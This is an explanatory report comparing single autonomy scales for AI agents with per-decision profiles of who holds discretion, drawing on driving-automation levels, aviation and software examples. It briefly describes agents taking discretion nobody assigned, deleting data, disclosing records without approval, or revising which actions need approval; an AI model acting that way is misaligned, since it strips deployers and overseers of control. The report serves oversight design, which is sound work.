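# Measuring Where in a Workflow an AI Agent Holds Discretion, Compared with How Much Autonomy It Has

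## Agents, workflows and decision points

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over several steps by using tools, such as a command shell, a database or a trading account. Companies now use agents to write software, keep servers running and place trades, and deployers need a way to state how much they are leaving to an agent. They can give it an autonomy level, a single rank on an ordered scale of how independently a system works, like the levels used for driving automation. They can also list the decisions in the work and record whether a person or the agent makes each one. The two methods can lead to different conclusions about which of two agents is more worrying, and a deployer who relies on the wrong method may put the safeguards in the wrong place.

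### The terms

Some definitions of "agent" include autonomy. The OECD's *Can we create a clear understanding of what agentic AI is* defines an agent as a system that senses its surroundings and acts on them "with a degree of autonomy", using tools where its goal requires them. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines an agent without reference to autonomy, as a compound software system that contains at least one AI model and operates and takes actions in an environment. This second definition is better suited to comparing ways to measure autonomy because it leaves open how much autonomy an agent has.

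A workflow is the ordered steps of a piece of work, whoever does each step. Programmers often use the word more narrowly. *Workflow vs. Agent*, a page on the developer platform Hugging Face, reports a common distinction in which a "workflow" runs language models and tools along predefined code paths, while an "agent" directs its own process. In the broader sense, a workflow can include agents. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) describes such a workflow as one that turns a user's goal into actions whose details emerge during execution. Nobody can therefore list every choice in advance, but a deployer can list the kinds of choice that will come up.

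A decision point is a place in a workflow where someone or something must choose one of several options, using some information and some criterion. *Defining AI-Native Systems* (Tan, 2026) formalizes this as a triple *d* = (*X*, *I*, *J*), where *X* is the set of admissible options, *I* is the information available at the moment of choice, and *J* is the criterion, a function that scores how well each option does under given conditions. A decider is any map from *I* to *X*. It can be a person, a fixed rule or a language model, and replacing one with another doesn't change the decision point. Tan wrote this definition for computer systems such as databases and caches, where *J* might be response time. In most other work, nobody writes *J* down as a function, and people may disagree about it. The triple is more useful there as a check, because someone who cannot name the options, the information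 and the criterion has probably not found a decision point.

Discretion is authority to choose among the options at a decision point without another party's approval. Lawyers have argued over the word for a long time. As Christie (1986), in *An Essay on Discretion*, puts it, everyone accepts that it has something to do with choice, and beyond that the consensus breaks down. The closest legal sense is one that Christie takes from the philosopher Ronald Dworkin, in which an official has discretion when no other official can review and reverse the decision, like a baseball umpire's call at second base. An agent's discretion can be weaker than the umpire's. It needs no approval beforehand, but someone may still overrule it later. For a code change that a colleague can revert, later is often soon enough. For a deleted database with no backup it is not. (Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025), in *AI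 Alignment at Your Discretion*, use the same word for the latitude of the annotators who judge model outputs, which is a separate matter.)

Christie also quotes a broader test from the legal scholar Kenneth Culp Davis, under which an officer has discretion whenever "the effective limits on his power" leave a free choice. By that test, an agent with an administrator's password would have discretion over everything the password opens. It is better to treat the password separately as a matter of access, meaning what an agent's credentials and tools technically let it read, change or delete. Coding tools already make this distinction. According to Anthropic's documentation for its coding agent, Claude Code, permission modes determine whether the agent asks before an action, and the sandbox and other isolation boundaries determine what the action can reach once it runs. An agent can have little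 access even when nobody supervises it. Feng and colleagues give the example of an agent that can run unsupervised in the background but whose only tool is a calculator.

An agent can also use access that it has no authority to use. Discretion is assigned when the deployer gave it to the agent, and taken when the agent exercised it without anyone having given it. *Agentic AI Autonomy Assessment* (2026), a framework for supply chains, makes a related distinction between authority, meaning which decisions an agent may make, and autonomy, meaning how independently it makes them in practice. Assigned and taken discretion can be hard to tell apart in real deployments, because people tend to specify the outcome they want and say much less about who makes which decisions along the way. *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a user who authorises information gathering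 and expects to keep control of the consequential decisions. If the user never says so and the agent makes one of those decisions, it is debatable whether its discretion was assigned or taken.

An incident is an event in which a deployed system caused or nearly caused loss, damage or an unauthorised change. *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) reproduces the OECD's definition, which covers injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of rights, and harm to property, communities or the environment. The OECD classes events that could plausibly lead to such harm separately, as hazards. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) also defines incidents by their effects. This report's definition includes near misses. It also includes unauthorised changes that hurt nobody, because an agent that changes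 a setting without permission may later do the same to a setting that matters.

### Seven decision points

To compare autonomy levels with lists of decision points, this report uses a working list of seven points: setting the goal and limits, gathering information, diagnosing, choosing the action, carrying it out, accepting the result, and stopping or handing back. We made this list for the comparison. No standard contains it, and other people divide the same work differently.

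*When Jev Helps and Hurts* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studies which judgments a language-model agent should pass to Jev, a specialised decision model. It lists ten decision functions in four stages (planning, execution, feedback and control). Whether to use a tool and which tool to use are separate functions, as are whether the evidence suffices to go on and whether the finished result meets the requirements. The list has an entry for interpreting the goal that came with the task, but none for setting it. That makes sense when both possible deciders are machines, but a list for dividing decisions between an agent and a person needs a separate entry for setting the goal.

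Both lists count stopping as a decision. So does *From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations* (2026), a survey of agents that keep computer services running, in which the agent's decision at any step may be a query, a test, an action, an escalation or a stop. The survey also represents discretion over actions as a set of allowed actions, which the agent may take "without a new human decision".

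Suppose an online shop has a bug that creates two accounts when a customer presses "create account" twice, and a maintainer asks a coding agent to fix it.

| Decision point | Options | Information | Criterion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting the goal and limits | Prevent new duplicates only, or clean up old ones too; put the billing records off limits or not | Complaints, the shop's plans | What the shop needs |
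| Gathering information | Which code, logs and customer records to read; whether to reproduce the bug | The complaint, the list of files | Enough evidence to name a cause, at tolerable cost |
| Diagnosing | The page sends the request twice; the server never checks for an existing account | Whatever the search turned up | Fit with the evidence |
| Choosing the action | Disable the button after one click; add a check on the server; add a database rule against duplicates, after merging or deleting the existing ones | The diagnosis | Removes the cause at acceptable risk |
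| Carrying it out | How to write the code; which commands to run, in what order, on which copy of the database; whether to back up first | The chosen fix, the state of the system | Faithful to the choice, no side effects |
| Accepting the result | Approve, ask for changes, reject | The changed code, test results | Meets the goal within the limits |
| Stopping or handing back | Finish, try again, undo, ask a person | Results so far, errors after release | Whether more work is likely to help |

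The decision points in these rows depend on one another. In Tan's terms, one decision point dominates another when the outcome of the first determines the options, information or criterion for the second. For example, if the button is diagnosed as the only cause, the database rule may never come up.

Carrying out a task can involve discretion, though it is the row people are most tempted to treat as mechanical. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* has an office example in which an assistant must prepare a report from approved records and can process them locally or use a hosted service. If the assistant uses the hosted service, it sends the records elsewhere, a disclosure that whoever asked for the report did not choose.

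After writing its fix, the agent opens a pull request, a proposal to add the change to the team's shared code. Colleagues review it and someone merges it. On the code-hosting platform GitHub, settings largely determine who may accept an agent's work. GitHub treats changes from its own agent, Copilot, like those of an outside contributor, so automated jobs on them wait until a person approves the run. A setting introduced in GitHub's *Optionally skip approval for Copilot coding agent Actions workflows* (2026) lets repository administrators remove that wait. If a repository requires approvals for a pull request, approval from the person who asked Copilot for the change does not count, and another reviewer has to approve it (GitHub, *Review output from Copilot*).

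The other reviewer no longer has to be human. GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026) describes an option that lets administrators count an approval from Copilot's reviewer towards the required number. The option is off by default, administrators can limit it to particular file paths, and new commits cancel the approval. The decider for "accepting the result" can therefore be a person in one repository and an AI system in another, even when both use the same products.

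The last three rows apply again at release, when the merged change reaches customers. Someone deploys the change, checks the error reports, and then leaves it in place, undoes it or calls for help. If a test fails, the work returns to diagnosis. The rows therefore list choices, and one bug fix may involve some of them several times.

Human approval also differs between rows. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users reject 39% of the agent's plans and 3% of its requests to take individual actions. Part of the gap may arise because most of these requests, as Anthropic notes, are probably for safe, routine commands. Even so, people seem to apply a good deal more scrutiny when they approve a plan than when they approve the actions that carry it out.

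### Two agents on one workflow

Two hypothetical agents, A and B, each share the work on the shop's bug with a person, who sets the goal. Agent A investigates, diagnoses the bug and chooses the fix, then the person makes the change, accepts it and decides when the work is finished. With agent B, the person investigates, diagnoses the bug and chooses the database rule as the fix, while B makes the change, accepts the result and decides when to stop.

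Existing products come close to both A and B. Claude Code has a plan mode, in which the agent reads files, runs commands to explore and writes a plan, and in most sessions cannot edit the source until the user approves. A user who then made the edits by hand would be working with something like A. GitHub (2025) described a workflow that partly resembles B, in which a person asks for changes in a comment, and Copilot makes them in the background and then requests a review. The person still does the merge, so a human still decides whether to accept the changes.

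It is not obvious which of the two is more autonomous. A does the part that people would usually call thinking, but it changes nothing in the shop, and the person who makes the change can refuse. It is uncertain how much control the power to refuse gives that person. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026) borrows a distinction from the economists Aghion and Tirole between formal authority, the right to decide on paper, and real authority, which goes to whoever controls information and initiative. A system that sets the options can gain real authority even while managers still approve the decisions. B has no say in what the fix should be, but it runs the command that merges or deletes the duplicate accounts, judges whether the command went well, and decides whether to run it again.

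And which is likelier to destroy data? That is a second question, and it need not have the same answer as the first.

### What a description is for

A decision profile lists who holds discretion at each decision point: 0 if a person decides, 1 if the agent proposes and a person approves, and 2 if the agent decides. An autonomy level replaces this list with a single rank. The question is whether the level or the profile gives a deployer more information about the incidents to expect. It is possible that neither gives much, and that access and the model's own behaviour account for most incidents.

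The question here is how well a description predicts incidents, but one that predicts them poorly can still be useful for other purposes. Feng and colleagues define five levels by the user's role, from operator to observer. They describe how an agent might work at each level, and later propose that a third party issue certificates to developers based on the levels. The levels are adequate for description if two people looking at the same agent pick the same level. Certification also requires that someone be able to check that the agent stays within its level. Prediction requires that agents with different ranks later have different incidents, in number or kind, when other conditions are alike. A scheme can meet the first two requirements and fail the third. Similarly, GitHub's requirement for a second reviewer may be sensible even if nobody can work out how many incidents it prevents.

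The purposes also conflict. The reporting framework from Perset and colleagues has 29 criteria for describing an incident. One optional criterion is the system's "maximum autonomy level", which has four steps, from no-action autonomy to high-action autonomy with the human out of the loop. No criterion covers which decisions the system controlled. This omission is defensible in a short form that strangers fill in, because they may not know more than the level. But structured records of this kind can test only the level as a predictor, not the profile. If agents A and B each lost the shop some accounts, the two reports might well show the same level, and a researcher could learn which decision had gone wrong only if someone had mentioned it in the free-text description.

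## The case for a single autonomy level

Engineers ranked automation on single scales long before anyone built an AI agent. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, reviewed how people operate underwater vehicles and their mechanical arms from a distance. Nobody at the time could build a fully autonomous undersea robot, so the practical question was how much help a computer should give a human operator. Sheridan and Verplank described ten levels of help. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, later reworded the list, roughly as follows:

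1. The computer offers no help, and the human does everything.
2. The computer offers a full set of options.
3. The computer narrows the options to a few.
4. The computer suggests one option.
5. The computer carries out its suggestion if the human approves.
6. The computer gives the human a limited time to veto, then acts.
7. The computer acts, and always tells the human afterwards.
8. The computer acts, and tells the human only if asked.
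9. The computer acts, and tells the human only if it decides to.
10. The computer decides everything and ignores the human.

For one decision, this order is hard to dispute. An operator with time to veto a manoeuvre has more control over it than one who hears about it afterwards. The list is also more detailed than a decision profile, which gives levels 7 to 10 the same entry, a 2. A job with several decisions is harder to place on the list, since the operator may be able to veto one and never hear about another.

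### The levels of driving automation

The usual model for agent scales is J3016, the six levels of driving automation that SAE International, an association of vehicle engineers, first issued in 2014. The current edition appears to be *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (April 2021), though a revision is under way. DIN, the German standards body, lists a committee draft, begun in August 2023, of the version that SAE publishes jointly with the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). The British standards catalogue lists the 2021 ISO/SAE edition as current but under review.

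SAE defines the levels by who performs which parts of the "dynamic driving task", the real-time work of driving in traffic. The task includes steering, controlling speed, watching for and responding to objects and events, planning manoeuvres and signalling. It leaves out deciding whether, when and where to travel.

| Level | Steering and speed | Watching the road and responding | Taking over on failure | Conditions |
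|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, no automation | Driver | Driver | Driver | Not applicable |
| 1, driver assistance | System does one, driver does the other | Driver | Driver | Limited |
| 2, partial | System | Driver | Driver | Limited |
| 3, conditional | System | System | A person who must be ready to take over | Limited |
| 4, high | System | System | System | Limited |
| 5, full | System | System | System | Unlimited |

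The conditions are the ones for which the maker designed the feature, such as dense traffic on a freeway or a particular city centre.

Adaptive cruise control, which keeps a distance from the car ahead while the driver steers, is Level 1. A Level 2 feature also steers, but the driver has to watch the road throughout and be ready to act without warning. Barbara Wendling, who chaired the SAE committee, explained the difference to SAE editors Brooke and Visnic using General Motors' Super Cruise. Drivers could take their hands off the wheel, but the feature was still Level 2 because it might miss something falling off the truck in front.

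At Level 3 the system does all of the driving while it is on. The joint edition, part of which iTeh Standards reproduces, gives the example of a traffic-jam feature that comes upon a crash scene and asks the person in the driver's seat to take over. A Level 3 system must be able to keep driving for at least several seconds after such a request. At Level 4 nobody has to be ready to take over. If a Level 4 vehicle fails in a city centre, it turns on its hazard flashers, parks on the shoulder and calls for help. A car that can sometimes pull over is still Level 3 if it can't do so every time, for instance on a bridge with no shoulder. Level 5 removes the limits on the conditions in which the system can drive. Božović (2026) explains in *If Waymo cars are Level 4 automation* that Waymo's driverless taxis count as Level 4.

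SAE assigns the level to the feature in use, so a single trip can involve several levels. The level depends on the role that the designers expect each party to play. A driver who stops watching the road with cruise control on is still responsible for watching it. The levels therefore describe only assigned discretion. On a scale built the same way, an agent that took discretion nobody had given it would stay at the same level.

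### What people do with a level

OEM Off-Highway reported that when SAE launched the levels, it wanted categories that engineers, lawyers and the press could all use. *SAE J3016 as a Learning Device for the Driving Automation Community* (2024), a ten-year review, credits J3016 with first giving the field a common terminology and later incorporating the human roles. Wendling remarked that even critics of the levels need them to have the argument. She also called J3016 an engineering standard that was never really aimed at the public, so its record among engineers is a stronger argument for it than its record of informing drivers.

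Agents have no equally settled vocabulary. Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, point out that people use the word "agent" both for a system that calls a tool and for one that pursues a long objective by itself. Reavis (2026), in *Leveling Up Autonomy in Agentic AI*, asks how a company can describe its agents to its board or its insurer without agreed terms. Reavis heads the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, and wants a shared vocabulary for agents like the one J3016 provided for cars. A level fits into a contract clause or a spreadsheet column, and readers can use it to compare two products at a glance, whereas they would need a key to read a profile with seven entries.

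Levels are also easy to write into rules. The US Department of Transportation used the six levels in its Federal Automated Vehicles Policy, according to Heavy Duty Trucking. ISO's *Intelligent transport systems*, a draft standard for partially automated driving within a lane, does not apply to systems of Level 3 or higher.

The driving levels are most useful at the point where responsibility for driving passes from the person to the car. Wendling said the committee wanted a "very bright line" between Levels 2 and 3. Below that line, the person in the driver's seat is driving, whatever the car is doing, while above it that person may do something else until the car asks for help. Wendling rejected the term "Level 2-Plus", which some suppliers advertise, because the person either has to keep watching or doesn't. She added that a company that promises Level 3 and delivers Level 2 exposes itself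 to serious liability.

One of Wendling's examples shows how fine the line between levels can be. A driverless vehicle gets stuck behind a double-parked car and can pass it only by crossing into the oncoming lane, so it signals a person in a control room. If that person steers it past with a joystick, the vehicle is Level 3. If the person sends instructions and the vehicle does the driving itself, it is Level 4, even if it follows the same path.

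Reavis wants an agent's autonomy level to determine its safeguards. At his Level 0, the AI system only informs people, who do everything themselves. At Level 1 a person approves each action, and at Level 2 a person approves a whole plan, which the system then carries out. At Level 3 the system acts alone within set boundaries, such as approving expenses up to $1,000, and refers anything else to a person. At Level 4 people only watch for anomalies and step in when they see one. At Level 5 the system sets its own goals, and Reavis thinks no company should deploy such a system today.

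Each step up would need approval from someone more senior, with more to lose. The business owner could approve a Level 1 system, while Level 2 might need a manager and the security team, Level 3 a review board, and Level 4 an executive who accepts the risk in writing. Reviews might go from yearly at Level 1 to weekly at Level 4. Reavis offers this as a sketch for discussion, and nobody has yet shown that companies using it have fewer incidents. He also insists that technical controls must enforce the level. He calls a policy "meaningless" if it confines an agent to development systems while the agent's credentials give it access to live ones.

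### Autonomy as a choice

Models improve quickly, so a scale based on what they can do would soon be out of date. Feng and colleagues avoid this by treating autonomy as a design decision, separate from capability. They describe five ways to build an agent with the same model, tools and request (explain the economic impact of generative AI in the United States), each with a different role for the user. An operator plans the research, and the agent suggests search terms or summarises a page on request. A collaborator divides the work with the agent, edits its plan and can take over at any time. A consultant can comment on the plan and the findings but can't edit them directly. An approver hears from the agent only when it is stuck or needs a password or confirmation for a consequential action. An observer can read the logs and press an off-switch.

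Feng and colleagues propose certificates that would state the highest level at which an agent may operate, given its model, tools and environment. To get one, a developer would submit an "autonomy case", evidence that the agent behaves at that level and no higher, and the certifying body would run its own tests. Adding a tool that could alter a database might invalidate the certificate until the developer renewed it.

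The test that Feng and colleagues suggest fits their theory badly, though. Testers would first run the agent without a user, then add user involvement round by round until the agent passed a success threshold. They would set the autonomy level by how much involvement the agent had needed. But an agent may need a user because its designers built it to ask, or because it is not very good. A careless agent that never asked for help could fail the early rounds and receive a low level. The test would then have measured capability, which they wanted to keep separate from autonomy.

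Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Separating Capability from Permission*, handle this better by giving each system two ratings. They work at ExxonMobil, where reviewers already screen AI projects for risk. Reviewers first rate what the system can do, from 1 (a model that returns a result when called) to 5 (a system that could run an entire operation). That rating caps the second, which is the level of autonomy the company permits. If the risk at the highest feasible level is unacceptable, the reviewers try a lower one, and if level 1 is still too risky, the developers have to redesign the system. The permitted levels are nicknamed for the human role: hands on, instructions on, eyes on, mind on and mind off. Zheng and colleagues expect most applications to stay within the first three.

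Zheng and colleagues describe two deployed systems. One finds and repairs gaps in drilling data. It can pursue an open-ended goal over many steps, which is capability level 4, but a badly judged repair can corrupt other data downstream. The company therefore runs it at allowed level 3, where a supervisor approves consequential actions and can reverse them. The other system helps engineers who face about 20,000 unstructured oil-field reports a year. It has capability level 3, but the company holds it to allowed level 2, advice only, because nobody can undo a wrong equipment choice once the equipment is down the well. Zheng and colleagues say the two cases demonstrate that the framework manages risk effectively. But they report no incidents before or after, so the cases show only that reviewers can assign the levels and give sensible reasons for them.

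Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, propose the scale closest to the levels of driving automation. It runs from A.0, where the system acts only as its principal (the person or people it works for) dictates, to A.5, where it performs all tasks without oversight. They argue that without such grades, regulators would hold very different agents to the same standard, burdening some needlessly and leaving others with too little oversight.

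| Level | Feng and colleagues: the user's role | Kasirzadeh and Gabriel: what the system does alone | Zheng and colleagues: what the company allows | Reavis: what people approve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | Nothing | None | People perform every action |
| 1 | Operator | A single task | A bounded task, when called | Each action |
| 2 | Collaborator | A range of tasks, with the principal ready to take over | Advice only | A plan or batch |
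| 3 | Consultant | Most tasks, with input on critical decisions | Actions under supervision | The boundaries |
| 4 | Approver | All tasks in certain circumstances | Open-ended work towards a set goal | Broad scope, with monitoring |
| 5 | Observer | All tasks | Decisions within set policies | Strategic oversight only |

The same number means different things in different columns. An agent that needs approval for every action is at level 1 for Reavis, while Zheng and colleagues could put it at level 3. Levels therefore make agents easy to compare only if everyone adopts one scale, as the car industry did. Both scales do, however, have a step at which people stop approving the work as it happens and rely on limits they set beforehand. It falls between levels 2 and 3 for Reavis and between levels 3 and 4 for Zheng and colleagues. This step is probably the best candidate for a clear line like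 the one between driving Levels 2 and 3.

These writers defend a single number for autonomy, to be read alongside other numbers, and none of them thinks it is a complete measure of risk. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel rate agents separately on efficacy (how much they can affect their environment), goal complexity and generality. They place AlphaGo, the program that plays the board game Go, at the same autonomy level as Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools, but two levels lower on efficacy. Reavis notes that the Cloud Security Alliance's risk score combines autonomy with the system's importance, its access permissions and how far damage could spread.

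### Why the number works for cars

Still, J3016 looks like an awkward precedent for a single autonomy level. SAE defines each level by who steers, who watches the road and who takes over, so the standard is a table of who does what, with a number for each row. Someone who prefers profiles can argue that the table is what makes the standard useful, and that an agent scale which copies only the numbers leaves out the useful part.

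The reply is that for cars the number loses almost nothing. Take four jobs: steering, controlling speed, watching the road and taking over on failure. If either a person or the system can do each one, there are 2⁴ = 16 combinations, and the SAE levels use six of them. Levels 0, 2 and 3 have one each, Level 1 has two, and Levels 4 and 5 share the last and differ only in conditions. Anyone who hears "Level 3" can write out the whole row. "Level 1" leaves one question open, whether the system is steering or controlling the speed. (Whether crash rates differ between levels is a separate matter, which only crash records can settle.)

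The jobs are so closely tied together that few combinations occur. A person who is steering has to look at the road anyway, so a system that takes over all of the looking but none of the steering is of little use. A system that can bring the car to safety after any failure must also be able to drive it.

SAE also limits the number of combinations by leaving some features and decisions out of its scale. Automatic emergency braking is common, but SAE excludes it because it acts only for a moment. It is roughly the reverse of Level 3, since a person drives and the system steps in when something goes wrong. SAE leaves out warning systems and the choice of destination as well. These exclusions are reasonable for describing who is driving, but they make the scale simpler than the way drivers and cars actually share the work.

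### What would have to hold for agents

With seven decision points and three possible entries for each, there are 3⁷ = 2,187 decision profiles, far more than five or six levels can distinguish. A level could summarise them fairly well if deployers always handed decisions over in the same order, so that an agent never had more discretion at a later point in that order than at an earlier one. Only 36 profiles would then be possible, and the profiles that shared a level would mostly be similar.

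*Agentic AI Autonomy Assessment* diagrams such an order. The agent first takes primary responsibility for executing tasks, then for forming them, then for breaking a goal into parts, and at the top levels for interpreting the goal. A person owns the goal throughout. Agent B, which carries out a fix that someone else chose for the online shop, roughly fits the bottom of this order. Agent A does not fit, because it diagnoses the bug and chooses the fix but executes nothing. ExxonMobil's oil-field assistant is much like Agent A. It searches the reports, picks out signs of equipment failure and recommends what to do, and the engineers carry out the recommendations.

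The existing scales may rank these two agents differently. Reavis would presumably put A at Level 0, since people perform every action, and B at Level 2 or higher. Zheng and colleagues' definitions also seem to place B above A. Feng and colleagues' ranking depends largely on who does the planning. B's user plans like an operator, while A's user shares the work more like a collaborator, so A could well rank higher.

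A single level could also work without a fixed order if one decision mattered far more than the others. Suppose most incidents happen when an agent carries out a change that nobody has approved. A scale that closely tracked this decision would then predict incidents nearly as well as the full seven-entry profile. The lower half of Reavis's scale is close to this, since it moves from approval of each action to approval of a plan and then to boundaries. This seems the most promising version of the case for levels because incident records could disprove it.

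The level would also have to mean something similar in different kinds of work. Every driver performs much the same task, so "steering" needs no explanation. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's A.1 allows "a single automated task", which for an agent could be renaming a file or merging customer accounts. Zheng and colleagues use reversibility to separate their levels 3 and 4, but that also depends on the work. They count a coding agent's change to a source repository as reversible, and commands to an industrial chemical process as not. Reviewers therefore have to know the work before they can assign the level, and two companies may reasonably disagree about which actions are reversible.

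Changes of level during a task are less of a problem. SAE attaches the level to the feature in use, and the same solution would work for a coding tool with several permission modes, each with its own level. Reavis also considers an agent that normally runs at Level 3 and drops to Level 1 when something looks wrong. But a single mode can contain decisions that call for different levels, and Reavis has no answer for this yet. He asks how to classify a system that warrants Level 3 for some actions and Level 1 for others "without making the framework unwieldy". A deployer who gave that system one number would have to choose between its highest level, which overstates its freedom in most of its work, and some average, which hides the actions where it has the most freedom.

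## The case for recording which decisions the agent controls

The mixed system that Reavis found hard to classify is a problem only if it must have a single number. The 2000 paper by Parasuraman and colleagues that reworded the ten levels also allows for such systems. It divides the work a machine can take over into four types: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision, and implementing the action. A designer can automate each type to a different degree, from fully manual to fully automatic.

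### Four stages

Suppose an air traffic controller is handling two aircraft on converging paths. Radar that detects their positions automates the first stage, and a program that predicts the conflict automates the second. Software that recommends a climb automates part of the third, and a link that sends the climb instruction directly to an autopilot automates the fourth. A control centre could have excellent radar and prediction and still leave every decision and instruction to the controller.

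Parasuraman and colleagues wanted designers to choose the four settings mainly by their effect on the people who work with the system, and then by factors such as reliability and the consequences of a wrong decision. They argued that automation changes people's work as well as replacing some of it, and may give them new coordination work. An air traffic controller who no longer looks for conflicts has a different job from one who no longer issues instructions, and will probably make different mistakes.

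*The Future of Air Traffic Control* (1998), a report by a National Academies expert panel, had already set a safety limit on one of these stages, "decision and action selection". The panel accepted high automation of this stage where uncertainty and risk were fairly low. For riskier tasks, it wanted the machine to do no more than suggest a preferred option, unless designers could guard against problems such as lost vigilance and fading skills. Because the limit applied only to this stage, a control centre could obey it and still automate its radar completely.

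The four stages match four of the seven decision points: gathering information, diagnosing, choosing the action and carrying it out. Setting the goal, accepting the result and stopping have no matching stage, perhaps because an operator in a control room or cockpit stays with the task throughout. Deployers sometimes let software agents accept the result and decide when to stop, so a list for agents needs both decisions. The four stages are still enough to distinguish the two agents in the online shop without deciding which is more autonomous overall. Agent A, which works out the fix, is high on the first three stages and low on the fourth, while agent B, which makes the change, is the reverse.

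Some critics think the stages keep the main fault of the ten levels, which is to imply that full automation is the goal. In a 2020 paper hosted by STS Roundtable, the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman says the stages refine the levels but still carry that underlying message. This criticism seems too strong, since the air traffic panel used a stage to say where automation should stop.

### Who decides, and who can change how

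Tan also produces a list of decisions, but starts from the design of computer systems. One running example is a cache, a small, fast memory for data a program will probably need again. When the cache is full, something has to choose which item to evict. That choice depends on earlier ones, and Tan orders them by dominance, the way one decision shapes another.

| Tan's level | What someone chooses | Example for a cache | How often | Stakes of each choice |
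|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, purpose | What the system is for | 99.9% of requests should take under two milliseconds | Not rated | Not rated |
| 1, design | Components, interfaces, rules that nothing may break | Give the eviction code an extra fact about each item | Rarely | Extreme |
| 2, implementation | The program behind an interface | Rewrite the eviction code | Seldom | High |
| 3, policy | The program's settings | Evict the least recently used item, or the least frequently used | Fairly often | Medium |
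| 4, runtime | One action | Evict this item now | Constantly | Tiny |

The choice made at each level determines the options at the level below. A design *D* determines the set *P<sub>D</sub>* of programs that would fit it. A program *p* from that set determines the family Θ<sub>*p*</sub> of policies it can follow. A policy *θ* from that family maps the system's state and the available information to an action. Tan uses three questions to assign a level to any decision about the system's behaviour that falls below the level of purpose. A decision belongs to level 4 if the system settles it only while running, and to level 3 if someone can revise it beforehand without changing code. If the code has to change, the decision belongs to level 2 when the change respects the existing interfaces, objective and rules, and to level 1 when it doesn't.

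Two kinds of decision fall outside this order. Allocation is the choice of who or what decides at each point. "The agent tunes the settings and people approve the changes" is an allocation, and a decision profile is in effect one too. Verification covers whether a proposed change may go live and how to undo it. An agent that writes new eviction code has made a level 2 decision, but someone else can make the separate decision of whether that code goes live.

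Tan then distinguishes occupancy (who or what makes a decision) from revision authority (who may change how it gets made), which people tend to confuse. Suppose engineers train a neural network to choose which items to evict from a cache. The network occupies level 4 and decides constantly, but it can't retune its own weights, rewrite the code that runs it or alter the cache's design. People installed it and maintain it. Tan says that such a component has no autonomy and is just "an expensive resident". If an automatic process retrains the network as traffic changes, the same cache has some autonomy, although someone watching a single eviction would notice no difference.

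The decision profile does not record this distinction. Two agents might both merge duplicate accounts for the shop without asking anyone, but one applies a matching rule that a maintainer wrote, and the other may rewrite the rule when it judges the matches to be poor. Both get a 2 for carrying out the action. The first can make only the mistakes its rule allows, though possibly thousands of times, while the second can introduce mistakes that the maintainer never considered.

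Perhaps the most important thing an agent could revise is the list of actions that need approval. In May 2026, cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes countries (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) issued guidance that requires a person to approve high-impact actions, according to CyberScoop. Under that guidance, CyberScoop reports, the system's designers decide which actions are high-impact, not the agent.

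Tan goes too far in dismissing occupancy when the goal is to forecast incidents, because a component that can't change anything about itself can still do damage. Tan describes how learned schedulers degrade unnoticed when workloads change, after their operators have stopped watching them. A level 4 decision has tiny stakes, but the system may make it millions of times, and a small error repeated that often can add up to an outage. A useful record would list both who makes each decision and who can change how it is made.

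Tan separates the decisions but then uses them to build a scale. A system's grade is the highest level at which an AI process can make revisions without a person. A self-tuning system revises its settings, and a self-rewriting one revises its programs. A self-architecting one would revise its own design, which Tan regards as an aspiration. Each grade includes the ones below it, because whoever picks a new program must also pick its first settings.

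Tan attaches different safeguards to different rungs. A self-rewriting system needs a way to detect when adjusting the settings no longer helps, a verification procedure for every new program, and a tested fallback that uses no AI. Tan calls self-rewriting without verification "an incident generator", but this is a design argument, and Tan does not count actual incidents.

### Airlines, oil drilling and software

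In a 2013 report published by the FAA, the US aviation regulator, a joint industry and government working group found that several airlines had written policies around a strict hierarchy of automation levels and later gave the levels up. After training pilots and flying with the policies, the airlines concluded that the policies were based on "a linear hierarchy that does not exist". An airliner has an autopilot that flies it, a flight director that shows the pilot where to steer, an autothrottle that controls the engines, and a computer that manages the route. Pilots switch these on separately and in many combinations. It isn't clear whether flying by hand with the autothrottle on is a higher or lower level than using the autopilot with manual thrust.

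As an example of why this matters, the working group described airlines that told pilots to turn off all the automation if they were confused about what it was doing. The group thought this advice might be too simple, because in some aircraft the better response could be to disconnect the autopilot and keep the automatic thrust. A pilot who thinks in levels of automation may consider only switching to the lowest one. A later FAA advisory recommendation took up the same finding, noting that airline policies had concentrated on the automated systems or on specified levels when they should have treated automation as a tool for managing the flight path.

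This is good evidence that a ranking can work badly for people who have to use it. It is weaker evidence for profiles, because the airlines dropped their levels and let pilots combine features as the situation required, but didn't write lists of who held which decision. The working group based the finding on interviews and other references, and did not compare accident rates before and after the change.

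Jamieson and Skraaning's *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design* describes a 2014 workshop where Clinton Chapman, a chief software architect at the drilling company Schlumberger, reported on an engineering group's review of two sets of levels of automation, including Sheridan and Verplank's. The group had spent five or six meetings on the review. Chapman asked whether anyone present found the idea useful, and nobody did. He told Jamieson that the engineers considered levels an abstraction that was not "fit for purpose" in designing drilling automation. One question at a workshop is weak evidence, but these people had a practical reason to want a scale that worked.

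Software companies now give their agents similarly uneven authority. For *Generative AI for trustworthy systems*, Bosch, Kazman and colleagues (2026) interviewed eighteen senior practitioners in March and April 2026. At an educational technology company, AI does much of the coding and language models review code that other models wrote, but people keep control of the architecture, the overall structure of the software. A practitioner at a company that modernises old business systems said, "I don't trust AI at all," yet the company runs autonomous agents that work out what old systems do and help to replace them. People there also make the high-stakes architectural decisions. In a team that builds driver assistance for cars, AI has little authority over the architecture of the whole system, moderate authority over building components, and growing authority over restructuring small modules.

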